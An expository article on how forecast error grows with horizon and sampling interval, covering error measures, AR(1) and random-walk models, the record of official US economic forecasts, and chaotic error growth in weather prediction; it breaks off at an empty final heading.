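# Forecast error, forecast horizon and sampling resolution in time series

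## Horizon, sampling interval and number of steps

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as a country's yearly output, a share's closing price or the hourly temperature at an airport. Forecasting it means estimating values after the last one recorded. Central banks, power companies, weather services and shops all do this, and their estimates usually get less accurate the further ahead they are.

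A forecast that reaches further ahead usually contains more points as well. Extending a monthly forecast from one year to two moves the final date twelve months later and increases the number of predicted values from 12 to 24. Either change might explain the larger errors. The two effects can be separated only by changing the sampling interval. Using daily records instead of monthly ones multiplies the number of values in the year by about thirty but leaves the final date the same. We can then ask whether forecast error grows with clock time, and whether it grows with the number of points when clock time is fixed.

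The *forecast origin* is the moment when the forecaster makes the forecast. The forecast uses no later data, so *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) identifies the origin with the last known data point. The *horizon*, T, is the clock time from the origin to the date being forecast; weather forecasters call it lead time. The *sampling interval*, Δ, is the clock time between neighbouring observations, so a fine resolution means a small Δ. The *number of steps* is H = T/Δ, and h numbers the individual steps from 1 to H.

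A forecast's "horizon" can mean either a number of time steps or a length of clock time. Packt's *Setting a forecast horizon*, part of a textbook on machine learning, counts time steps, so 24 hours of half-hourly electricity data make a horizon of 48. IBF's *Forecast Horizon*, an entry in a glossary for business forecasters, uses clock time, so a forecast prepared two months ahead has a horizon of two months. The difference matters only when the sampling interval changes. "Error grows with the horizon" then has two meanings, and a switch from half-hourly to quarter-hourly meters would double the textbook's horizon even though the forecast still covers the same 24 hours. Whether a forecast is "multi-step" also depends on the sampling interval, since Hansen (2012), in *Time Series and Forecasting Lecture 3 Forecast Intervals, Multi-Step Forecasting*, applies the term to any forecast with h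 greater than 1. Forecasting next year's inflation takes one step with yearly data and twelve with monthly data.

For a horizon of one year the count runs as follows.

| Sampling interval Δ | Number of steps H in one year |
|---|---|
| Year | 1 |
| Quarter | 4 |
| Month | 12 |
| Week | 52 |
| Day | 365 |
| Hour | 8,760 |

Some of these figures are rounded. R-bloggers' *Seasonal periods* (2014) gives the average year as 365.25 days, 52.18 weeks or 8,766 hours, but adds that most time series functions in the statistical language R accept only whole numbers. A period of 52 weeks is a day and a quarter shorter than the average year, and the difference adds up to a full week after five to six years.

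Some series are recorded only during certain hours. OTexts' *Complex seasonality*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, uses the number of calls to a North American bank in each five-minute interval, on weekdays from 7:00 to 21:05. That makes 169 intervals a day and 845 a week, whereas a week without gaps would have 2,016. For such a series, T/Δ gives the number of steps only if T excludes the closed hours.

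### Stocks and flows

The effect of a finer interval on the values depends on whether the quantity is a *stock* or a *flow*. A stock is a value at a moment, such as a price, an interest rate or a temperature. A flow is a sum over an interval, such as sales, rainfall or the bank's calls.

Replacing monthly records of a price with daily ones adds new values but leaves the existing ones, such as the price on 31 December, unchanged. Sales are totals over an interval, so they get smaller as the interval gets shorter. A shop that sells 3,650 units a year sells about 304 a month and 10 a day. An error of 2 units is 20 percent of a day's sales but about 0.05 percent of the year's. Comparing the raw daily error with the raw yearly error therefore does not show which forecast was better, which is partly why forecasters have devised scale-free measures.

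Stocks and flows also differ in their natural target, which is usually the value on the last day of the horizon for a stock and the total over the whole horizon for a flow. An average over the period resembles a flow because every interval contributes to it. For example, Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, forecast the average of a variable over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. This is usually easier than forecasting its value in the fiftieth year, because highs and lows within the period partly cancel.

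### Measuring the error

The *forecast error* is the observation minus the forecast, the convention in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. A positive error means the forecast was too low. Errors of opposite sign cancel in a plain average, so forecasters either square them or take their absolute values. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squares, and its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the data. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the absolute values. If three temperature forecasts have errors of 1, −2 and 3 degrees, the MSE is about 4.7, the RMSE about 2.2 degrees and the MAE 2 degrees. The RMSE is larger than the MAE because squaring gives the largest error more weight.

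The choice between squared and absolute errors also changes which forecast is best. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, squared errors reward a forecast of the mean and absolute errors a forecast of the median. The mean and median are equal for a symmetric distribution but can differ widely for a skewed one. Suppose a spare part sells ten units on one day in five, at random, and none on the others. A daily forecast of 0, the median, has an MAE of 2, and a forecast of 2, the mean, has an MAE of 3.2. The order reverses under MSE, which is 20 for the median and 16 for the mean. This matters for sampling because means add up over time and medians do not. A year of daily mean forecasts sums to 730 units, the correct expected total, while a year of daily medians sums to zero. Finely sampled records of a flow are often skewed in this way, with many empty intervals.

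To measure how error changes with the number of steps ahead, h, a forecaster makes forecasts from many successive origins (rolling-origin evaluation) and computes a separate RMSE for each h. A single average over all steps combines errors from near and distant steps, so averages for different horizons are hard to compare.

Long horizons leave few independent forecasts to evaluate. Lunsford and West had roughly 150 years of data per series and used the first 48 years for the initial fit. For growth in output per head, this left 93 ten-year forecasts, of which at most ten did not overlap, and 53 fifty-year forecasts, of which only two did not overlap. Daily data over the same period would add thousands of forecast origins, but there would still be only two non-overlapping fifty-year forecasts.

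The measures so far apply to forecasts of a single number. Many forecasters issue a distribution, which gives a probability for every range of outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) as the most popular score for real-valued variables in meteorology. The CRPS compares two curves. One gives, for each value, the predicted probability that the outcome will be that value or less; the other jumps from 0 to 1 at the value that occurred. The score is the squared gap between the curves, added up over all values, and a lower score is better.

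The CRPS also equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws, which is easier to compute by hand. A forecast that gives even odds to 0 and 2 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if the outcome is 1, and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 if the outcome is 5. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so single-value and distributional forecasts can be compared on the same scale. The CRPS is also a *proper* score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they actually believe in.

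### White noise, random walk and AR(1)

How fast forecast error grows depends on how the series moves, and three simple models cover much of the range of possible behaviour. They differ mainly in *stationarity*. A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. Hewamalage and colleagues use the strong form of this definition, in which any window of consecutive values has the same joint distribution wherever it falls in the series. A series with a trend, a seasonal cycle or a sudden shift in level is not stationary.

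*White noise* is a stationary series of unrelated shocks with mean zero and constant variance. An example is a series of fair die rolls with 3.5 subtracted from each. Past rolls carry no information about later ones, so the best forecast under squared error is always zero, and its RMSE is 1.71 at every horizon.

A *random walk* is a running total of random shocks: yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ₊₁, where ε is white noise. Starting from 100, shocks of 1.5, −1.5 and 2.5 take the series to 101.5, 100 and 102.5. Each shock stays in the total permanently, and the series has no level it tends to return to, so it is not stationary. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, the series rises or falls on average, and *Linear models for non-stationary and seasonal time series*, a set of university notes, calls this a random walk with drift. Hewamalage and colleagues list stock prices, wind speed and wind power among series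 that are close to random walks.

Between the two lies the *first-order autoregression*, or AR(1), in which each value keeps a fixed fraction φ of the last deviation from the mean and adds a new shock:

yₜ₊₁ − μ = φ(yₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁

When φ = 0, the series is white noise around the mean μ, and when φ = 1, it is a random walk. It is stationary when φ is between −1 and 1. Hansen applies the equation h times, which shows that the best forecast of the deviation from the mean h steps ahead is φʰ times the current deviation. If φ is 0.8 from day to day and today is 10 degrees warmer than average, the forecasts for the next three days are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 degrees above average, and the forecast for the tenth day is 1.1 degrees above.

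Estimates of φ for economic series cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Lunsford and West estimated φ from yearly data for up to 18 countries, after converting series with an obvious upward trend, such as output and consumer prices, to growth rates. The median estimate was 0.10 for productivity growth, 0.24 for growth in output per head, 0.62 for inflation, 0.90 for short-term interest rates and 1.00 for long-term ones. After five years, an AR(1) retains 9 percent of a deviation with the inflation figure and 59 percent with the figure for short-term rates. Small differences in φ matter a good deal over five years. The middle half of the estimates for short-term rates ran from 0.80 to 0.96, which would leave 33 to 82 percent of a deviation. All these coefficients are for a step of one year, and the same variable observed monthly would have a different coefficient.

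### Reference forecasts

An RMSE of 2 is hard to interpret without the RMSE of a simple reference forecast. One such reference is the *naive forecast*, which repeats the last observed value at every step. Its seasonal version repeats the value from one season earlier, which is 845 steps back for the bank's weekly pattern. The other reference is the *long-run average* of the series, or unconditional mean.

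For the die rolls, the long-run average is the best possible forecast, with an RMSE of 1.71. The naive forecast has an RMSE of 2.42 because its error includes the noise in the last roll as well as in the next. For a random walk without drift, the naive forecast is the best possible and the long-run average is a poor one. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any more elaborate method that seems to beat the naive forecast there has done so by chance.

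For an AR(1), the better reference forecast depends on the forecast horizon. Let V be the long-run variance of the series. Forecasting the long-run average gives an MSE of V at every horizon. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, so its error at horizon h is the difference between two values h steps apart. Its MSE is 2V(1 − φʰ), which is smaller than V only while φʰ exceeds one half. With the median coefficients above, the naive forecast would beat the average up to one year ahead for inflation, up to six years ahead for short-term interest rates, and at no horizon for output growth.

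Choosing the wrong reference can be badly misleading. Lunsford and West built forecast intervals that should contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. For highly persistent variables at a ten-year horizon, intervals centred on the past average and computed as if the yearly values were independent contained the outcome only 13 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for random-walk intervals (both figures are medians across many series). For variables that looked stationary, the random-walk intervals contained the outcome 95 percent of the time because they were far too wide, typically between six and seven times as wide as the ones centred on the average.

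A stationary series has a maximum horizon beyond which a forecast is no more informative than the unconditional mean. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast* (2007), a Bank of Canada study, starts from this fact and notes that weather services seldom publish forecasts beyond that limit, whereas economists have little shared knowledge of what their limit is.

### Two parts of the error

Even a forecaster who knew the true process and its parameters exactly would make some error. This is the *irreducible error*, and it accounts for all of the 1.71 in the die-roll example. Real forecasters know neither the process nor its parameters, so a wrong form of model or imprecise parameter estimates add *model error*. *Long-horizon forecasting*, from the documentation of the forecasting program metaforecast, makes a similar distinction when it attributes the loss of accuracy at long range to "decreasing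 predictability and error propagation along the horizon". Model error is a broader concept than error propagation, which is how model error carries forward in a recursive forecast, where a one-step model takes its own output as the next input.

An RMSE computed from actual forecasts combines error from the series' unpredictability with error from the model. An RMSE that rises with h could therefore come from a perfect model of an unpredictable series or a poor model of a predictable one.

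## Why uncertainty grows as the target date recedes

Irreducible error usually grows with the horizon, because more unforeseen events can happen before a distant date than before a near one. How fast it grows depends on how long the effect of each event lasts.

### Adding up future shocks

Many series are weighted sums of present and past shocks:

yₜ = μ + ψ₀εₜ + ψ₁εₜ₋₁ + ψ₂εₜ₋₂ + …

Each ε is an independent shock with mean zero and variance σ². The weight ψⱼ is the effect that a shock of size 1 still has j steps later. A shock enters at full size, so ψ₀ = 1. If a strike cuts a factory's output by 100 units this month and ψ₃ is 0.5, output three months later will still be 50 units lower because of the strike.

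At the forecast origin, the forecaster knows all the shocks so far and can calculate what will remain of each by the target date. The next h shocks have yet to occur, and the best guess for each is zero. The forecast error is whatever those h shocks turn out to contribute:

eₜ₊ₕ = ψ₀εₜ₊ₕ + ψ₁εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + ψₕ₋₁εₜ₊₁

The MSE is the expected square of this sum. The shocks are independent, so the product of any two different ones averages zero and only the squares are left:

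MSE(h) = σ²(ψ₀² + ψ₁² + … + ψₕ₋₁²)

The term ψ₀² comes from the shock on the target date, which has had no time to fade. The term ψₕ₋₁² comes from the first shock after the origin, which has had h − 1 steps to fade or build up. Moving the target one step further away adds another square to the sum, and a square is never negative, so the MSE cannot fall. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012), in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*, prove the formula for ARMA models, the standard family that combines autoregressions with moving averages of shocks. They call this part of the error the "characteristic error".

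The same sum explains why forecast errors come in runs. Hansen writes out the AR(1) case and notes that the h-step error is a moving average of h consecutive shocks. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven of their twelve shocks, so if one is badly wrong, the other probably is too.

### Random walk, AR(1) and a changing trend

In a random walk, shocks never fade, so all the weights are 1 and the MSE is hσ². The RMSE is therefore σ√h, which doubles only when the horizon quadruples. Positive and negative shocks partly cancel; if they all had the same sign, the RMSE would grow in proportion to h.

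In an AR(1) a fraction φ of each shock survives each step, so ψⱼ = φʲ. The squares form a geometric series, which adds up to

MSE(h) = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²)

As h increases, φ²ʰ shrinks towards zero and the MSE approaches V = σ²/(1 − φ²), the long-run variance of the series. This levelling off is called *saturation*, and it happens because the effects of old shocks fade about as fast as new shocks arrive.

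After h steps, the MSE has reached a fraction 1 − φ²ʰ of its ceiling, so φ determines how quickly it approaches that ceiling. With the median yearly coefficients that Lunsford and West estimated, the MSE after one year reaches 94 percent of its ceiling for growth in output per head, 62 percent for inflation, and only 19 percent for short-term interest rates.

Error can also grow faster than in a random walk. Suppose each shock permanently moves the level of the series and also changes its slope by β times the shock. The weights are then ψⱼ = 1 + βj, so the effect of a shock grows with time. With β = 0.1, a shock of 1 unit raises the series by 2.1 units eleven steps later. At long horizons, the sum of the squared weights grows roughly with the cube of h, and the RMSE with h to the power 1.5. The table gives the RMSE for all three series when σ = 1.

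| Steps ahead | AR(1), φ = 0.9 | Random walk | Changing slope, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 5.50 |
| 24 | 2.29 | 4.90 | 11.07 |
| 48 | 2.29 | 6.93 | 25.12 |

One step ahead, the three series are equally hard to forecast. At step 12, the RMSE for the AR(1) is already close to its ceiling of 2.29, while the RMSE for the changing slope is two and a half times as large. With only a short test period, a forecaster could easily mistake one of these series for another, and would then badly misjudge the error at step 48.

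The extra error in the last column comes from uncertainty about the slope. If the forecaster knows the slope exactly, it adds nothing to the error. For a series that is white noise around a known straight line, all the weights after ψ₀ are zero and the RMSE is σ at every horizon, even though the series may climb without limit. A random walk with a known drift also has the same forecast error as one without drift.

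The results above assume that the size of a typical shock is fixed. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2017), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, work out the error of an AR(1) in which the logarithm of the shock variance follows a random walk, so large shocks can become more or less common over time. The expected variance of a future shock then rises with its distance, because an increase in the log variance raises the variance by more than an equally likely decrease lowers it. If the log variance typically moves by 0.2 a quarter, the expected shock variance ten years ahead is 2.2 times the present one. Under this assumption, the error has no ceiling even for an AR(1) with φ well below 1, although it may seem to level off for a long time.

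### The argument from information

A more general argument for growing error needs no weights and no particular model. Someone forecasting December's unemployment rate in September has all the data available in June, plus three more months of it. She could always repeat the best June forecast, so her own best forecast cannot have a larger expected squared error.

That argument compares two origins for the same target date. We usually want to compare two target dates from the same origin, such as December and the following March as seen from September. If the series is stationary, a six-month forecast has the same expected squared error whatever its target date. The September forecast of March is then as hard as the June forecast of December, which is at least as hard as the September forecast of December. So the expected error cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. Patton and Timmermann (2011)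 give this proof in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* and add that the error strictly rises if relevant information arrives between the two origins. They also show that the argument holds for every measure of loss for which the best forecast is the mean.

The best forecasts also stay closer to the average as the horizon grows. The best forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, since otherwise the forecaster could use the correlation to improve it. The variance of the series is therefore the variance of the forecasts plus the MSE. Because the MSE rises with the horizon, the variance of the forecasts must fall. For an AR(1), the forecasts have variance φ²ʰV and the errors have the remaining (1 − φ²ʰ)V. If an economist's forecasts for three years ahead vary more than her forecasts for next quarter, we can tell before any outcome is known that something is wrong with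 them.

Patton and Timmermann applied such tests to the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared before policy meetings. Their main sample covered 79 quarters from 1981 to 2000, with horizons from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. The variance of the forecasts for the GDP deflator, a broad price index, rose with the horizon when it should have fallen. For consumer price inflation, it first rose and then fell. A combined test rejected optimality at the 5 percent level for both inflation series and for output growth. Part of the growth of error with the horizon in real forecasts may therefore come from suboptimal forecasting.

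### When error does not grow

The information argument shows that the error cannot fall as the horizon grows, but it can stay flat. Suppose a statistical office publishes, each month, the total of some quantity over the latest three months, and the monthly amounts are unrelated to one another. Two of the three amounts are already known when forecasting one month ahead, one is known two months ahead, and none is known three or more months ahead. If the monthly amounts have a standard deviation of 1, the RMSE is 1.00 one month ahead, 1.41 two months ahead, and 1.73 from the third month onwards. This is a *moving average* process, in which the weights become exactly zero after a few steps. Any process that combines only the current shock and the q shocks before it has a flat error from step q + 1 onwards.

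Error can fall as the horizon lengthens if some target dates are easier to forecast than others. A solar farm produces nothing at midnight, whatever the weather, while its output at noon depends on cloud. At six in the evening, a forecast for midnight is 6 hours ahead and has zero error, a forecast for noon is 18 hours ahead and may have a large error, and a forecast for the next midnight is 30 hours ahead and again has zero error. Output is not stationary here, because its variance depends on the time of day, so we cannot reason from one target date to another. A sensible comparison uses forecasts for the same hour, such as noon tomorrow and noon the day after.

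Patton and Timmermann give an economic example. The volatility of US output growth fell sharply around 1984, a change that economists call the Great Moderation. In 1982, a one-year-ahead forecast targeted a year that was still volatile, while a three-year-ahead forecast targeted a calmer one and could well have had the smaller expected error. If the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of growth had halved in between, the expected squared error would have been four times as large for the nearer year. Keeping the target dates the same and varying only the forecast origin avoids this problem. Patton and Timmermann prove that the average error over a fixed set of target dates cannot fall as the horizon lengthens, even if the dates differ greatly in volatility.

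Comparing errors across horizons can mislead when the forecasts do not cover the same dates at every horizon. Patton and Timmermann repeated their Greenbook tests on a larger sample of 89 quarters, which had extra short-horizon forecasts from the early years and extra long-horizon ones from the later years. In this sample, the errors for consumer price inflation significantly violated the rule that error should not fall as the horizon lengthens. The unequal mix of dates is a plausible reason, because inflation was more volatile in the early years.

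A poor model can produce the same pattern in a perfectly stationary series. Patton and Timmermann use the process yₜ = 0.1yₜ₋₁ + 0.8yₜ₋₂ + εₜ, in which each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one but 0.85 with the one before that. Predicting each value only from the previous one gives an MSE of 0.75V, while predicting it only from the value two steps earlier gives 0.28V, so the two-step forecast is much better. Fitting an AR(1) and applying it twice gives 0.64V at two steps, which is still below 0.75V. With the correct model, the shock formula gives 0.270V at one step and 0.273V at two, so error rises slightly with the horizon, as it should. A falling error in such a case is a sign that the short-horizon forecast has left information unused. Estimating parameters from limited data can also make total error fall with the horizon, as Grigoryeva and Ortega found.

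### The record of official economic forecasts

The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' projections with error bands based on past forecast errors. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) describe the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. They collected forecasts from six sources: the Fed's policy committee, its staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two surveys of private forecasters. For each horizon, they computed each source's RMSE from 1996 to 2015 and averaged the results across sources. They preferred past errors to simulations from an economic model because the errors come from forecasts people made at the time. The figures therefore include model error as well as irreducible error.

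The table gives these averages in percentage points. The first column is the number of quarters from publication to the fourth quarter of the target year. Growth and inflation are changes over the four quarters ending in that quarter, and unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate are levels. The last row is the standard deviation of each series over the same 20 years.

| Quarters ahead | GDP growth | Consumer price inflation | Unemployment rate | Treasury bill rate |
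|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 2.06 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 2.20 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 2.19 | 1.02 | 1.90 | 2.41 |
| 15 | 2.03 | 1.07 | 1.98 | 2.80 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Inflation errors level off at about 1 point after a year, and growth errors at about 2 points before the end of the second year. Errors for unemployment and the bill rate keep growing for three years or more. We would expect this order from the yearly AR(1) coefficients, which are low for growth, moderate for inflation and high for interest rates. Small ups and downs at long horizons mean little because fewer sources forecast that far ahead, and some of them forecast annual averages, which are easier to predict than a single quarter.

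Much of the early rise in error for growth forecasts comes from the way the target is defined. A forecast for the current year has four unknown quarters if it is published in the first quarter, but only about one if it is published in the fourth. Error accumulates here as it does in the three-month total. If quarterly growth rates were unrelated and the error for one unknown quarter were 0.88, the RMSE would be 1.24 with two unknown quarters, 1.52 with three and 1.76 with four, and would then stop rising. The measured values are 1.26, 1.40 and 1.62, then 1.75 for the first horizon in the following year. This calculation therefore accounts for most of the increase, leaving only the later rise from about 1.8 to a little over 2 to explain. Reifschneider and Tulip warn that the apparent accuracy of near-term forecasts is partly an artefact of quarters that have already been published.

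Unemployment is a level, so this explanation does not apply. The RMSE of its forecasts doubles between two and four quarters ahead and more than triples between two and six. For a random walk, it would grow by 41 and 73 percent. The early growth looks more like that of the series with a changing slope, which makes sense if a rise in unemployment tends to continue for several quarters. Beyond two years the growth slows, as it must if unemployment eventually returns to a normal range.

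The RMSE of the bill rate forecasts grows almost exactly as it would for a random walk, but this is partly a coincidence. Starting from 1.40 at four quarters, square-root growth predicts 1.98 at eight and 2.42 at twelve, and the measured values are 1.94 and 2.41. However, the twelve-quarter forecasts were on average 1.49 points too high, and the square of that average error is 38 percent of the MSE. Without this bias, the twelve-quarter RMSE would have been about 1.9. Reifschneider and Tulip suggest that part of the bias came from a long decline in the normal level of interest rates, which forecasters were slow to recognise. That is a mistake about the process, and independent shocks accumulating around a known process would not produce it.

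Breitung and Knüppel (2017), in *How far can we forecast?*, call a forecast useless once its error variance is no smaller than the variance of the series. By this standard, the forecasts of growth and inflation stop being useful at about five quarters, those of the bill rate at a little over two years, and those of unemployment between two and a half and three years. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because the standard deviation measures distances from the average of the same 20 years, which nobody knew in advance. Even so, the RMSE of an optimal forecast of a stationary series would approach the standard deviation from below, whereas the RMSEs of the official forecasts exceed it. Some of the long-range error must therefore come from bias, imperfect models or an unusual 20 years.

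Reifschneider and Tulip found little difference in accuracy between the six sources. Their RMSEs usually differed by only one or two tenths of a point, and the correlations between their errors were typically 0.85 to 0.98. This suggests that most of the error came from events that nobody foresaw, such as the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Some of the error may still have been reducible, because forecasters who learn from the same past can make the same mistake, as they did with interest rates.

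The Fed's bands run from one RMSE below the projection to one RMSE above it, which should cover about 70 percent of outcomes if errors are roughly normal. Depending on the horizon, 63 to 78 percent of past growth errors and 73 to 85 percent of past unemployment errors fell within such a band. In its March 2025 projections, the Federal Reserve (2025) set the band for GDP growth at 1.5 percentage points either side of the median for 2025, 2.0 for 2026 and 2.2 for 2027. The corresponding first-quarter figures for 1996 to 2015 were 1.62, 2.13 and 2.05, so the pattern had changed little.

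Error bands are narrower for an average over several years than for a single year. CBO (2023) used its past errors to estimate a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent over the next five years. That range is about 1.25 points either side of its middle, compared with about 2 points for one year in the Fed's bands. If errors of 2 points in each year were unrelated, the five-year average would have an error of 0.9 points. CBO's band is wider than that, which suggests that forecasters who are too optimistic about one year tend to be too optimistic about the next.

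The size of forecast errors at every horizon also changes over time. Reifschneider and Tulip found much larger errors for growth and unemployment in 1996 to 2015 than in 1988 to 2007, mainly because the later window includes the financial crisis and the slump that followed. In a survey of US professional forecasters with data from as early as 1969, Clark and colleagues found that error variances shrank with the Great Moderation and rose temporarily in each recession, most sharply in the one that began in 2007. Variances at different horizons moved closely but not perfectly together. Forecast distributions that allowed for these changes had better CRPS values than distributions based on a moving window of past errors. Error bands based on a 20-year average can therefore be too wide in calm years and too narrow in a crisis at every horizon.

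## Error growth in chaotic systems

The errors in the previous section came from shocks that arrived after the forecast origin. Error can also grow without new shocks if the system is chaotic, meaning that it amplifies small differences in its starting state.

The logistic map, which turns x into 4x(1 − x) at every step and keeps it between 0 and 1, is a simple example. If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, the gap between them is 0.0005 after four steps, 0.028 after eight and 0.41 after twelve. A forecaster who knows the rule but misjudges the start by 0.0001 therefore has almost no useful information about the twelfth value.

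The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this behaviour in a computer simulation of the weather. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* recounts how he typed 0.506 from a printout instead of the full 0.506127 and got a dramatically different forecast. Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) then showed that solutions that never repeat are ordinarily unstable in this way.

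### The Lyapunov exponent and the doubling time

While the error is small, it grows on average by a constant percentage per unit of time:

e(t) = e(0) exp(λt)

Here e(0) is the error at the forecast origin and λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring states separate. If λ is positive, the error doubles every (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. For the logistic map λ is ln 2 per step, so the error doubles at each step on average, and twelve doublings turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.41. Single steps can differ greatly from the average, as in the third step of the example, where the gap shrank by 70 percent. Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995), in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell*, warn that an average doubling time may not be typical, because some starting states are easier to forecast from than others.

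Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance. Setting e(T) equal to the tolerance and solving for T gives the usable horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance/e(0))

Halving the initial error e(0) extends the forecast horizon T by (ln 2)/λ, which is one doubling time, however small the error already is. With a doubling time of two days and a tolerance of 32 times the initial error, the forecast horizon is ten days. If the tolerance stays fixed, halving the initial error extends the horizon to twelve days, and extending it to twenty days requires dividing the original initial error by 32.

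This growth depends on elapsed time. A step of length Δ multiplies the error by exp(λΔ), so with a two-day doubling time, a 6-hour step multiplies it by 1.09 and a 24-hour step by 1.41. Forty 6-hour steps and ten 24-hour steps both cover ten days, and both multiply the error by 32. Dividing the same period into more steps therefore doesn't increase this kind of error if the model has the same dynamics at both step lengths. Machine-learned weather models trained on different step lengths may not meet this condition.

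Exponential error growth ends when the forecast and the outcome differ as much as two states picked at random. The mean squared difference between two unrelated states is 2V, where V is the long-run variance. A chaotic model that runs past this point therefore has twice the mean squared error of a forecast that gives the long-run average.

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, described growth and saturation with one equation:

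de/dt = ae − be²

For small errors the second term is negligible and the error grows exponentially at rate a. Growth stops when e reaches a/b. If we measure e as a fraction of this ceiling, e/(1 − e) grows exponentially throughout. An error therefore takes one doubling time to rise from a third of the ceiling to a half, and another to rise from a half to two thirds.

### Measured doubling times

Theory shows that small errors in the atmosphere will grow but, as Lorenz (1975) noted, not how fast. Meteorologists estimate the rate by running a model from two slightly different states. For his 1982 study, Lorenz found pairs of such runs in the archive of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The one-day and two-day forecasts for the same date come from the same model started from slightly different states, so the difference between them can serve as a small error.

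He used 100 winter days and the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, which has about half of the atmosphere's mass below it. The smallest average gap was 25 metres and took about 3.5 days to double. The fitted equation had a ceiling of 110 metres and a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. The two doubling times are consistent because 25 metres is 23 percent of the ceiling, and the equation gives a doubling time of 3.6 days from that point.

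Earlier models had given doubling times of four days (1965), five days (1966) and three days (1969). Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report a doubling time of about one day for errors of the size found in current forecasts. However, they measure error by the variance of the wind between runs. A variance that doubles in one day corresponds to an error that doubles in two, so their result is close to the 1982 figure.

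### A limit that better observations cannot remove

If errors grow at a single exponential rate, a forecast can reach any horizon as long as the initial error is small enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might have a finite forecast horizon however small the initial error, because it contains motions of many sizes. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, explains that his 1963 equations could not settle this because they do not describe how motions of different sizes interact.

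Errors in a thunderstorm double in hours or less, while errors in a large weather system take days. Small-scale errors therefore saturate quickly, and they then disturb the motions one size larger, which saturate in turn. Suppose an error needs 5 days to pass from motions half the largest size to the largest ones, and each halving of size cuts the time needed to 63 percent. The total time from an ever smaller starting scale is

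5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Each smaller scale that is observed perfectly adds less time to the forecast horizon than the one before, and the horizon never exceeds 13.5 days. If errors instead grew at a single exponential rate, each halving of the initial error would add the same number of days.

The figure of 63 percent depends on how kinetic energy is distributed across sizes of motion. If energy falls with wavenumber k (the number of waves around the globe) as k⁻ᵖ, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). For p = 5/3, halving the size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. For p = 3, the time is the same at every size, so the series becomes 5 + 5 + 5 + …, which has no finite sum, and there is no limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* says the primary objection to Lorenz's model is that it emphasised the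 5/3 law at the scale of large weather systems, where theory and observation favour p = 3. Selz and Craig put the transition between the two laws at about 400 km. A few equal terms above that size and a shrinking series below it still have a finite sum, so by this simple estimate the objection affects how long the limit is more than whether it exists.

Selz and Craig tested the argument with ICON, a physics-based model developed partly by the German Weather Service. They started five runs from almost identical states on 26 June 2021, with differences a thousandth the size of the usual uncertainty. On the finest grid, the wind variance between runs grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes. After about two days, growth slowed to one doubling a day.

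Selz and Craig then repeated the experiment on coarser grids with ten sizes of initial error. Each reduction in the initial error, down to about a tenth of today's uncertainty, lengthened the forecast as a constant growth rate would predict. Further reductions gained less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. At a constant doubling time of one day, cutting the error to a thousandth would have added about 20 days. The exact limit depends on the threshold, which they set at a quarter of the saturated variance. All the runs started from the same date.

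Two weeks is therefore a rough figure with more than one origin. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to an extrapolation from the five-day error-doubling time estimated in 1966. Lorenz's own 1969 estimate was about three weeks, according to Science News. In later simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

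Small-scale errors may also matter less in practice than Lorenz's argument suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the initial errors in simulations of two winter storms were largest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts without a cascade of error from the smallest scales.

### Searching for a better starting state

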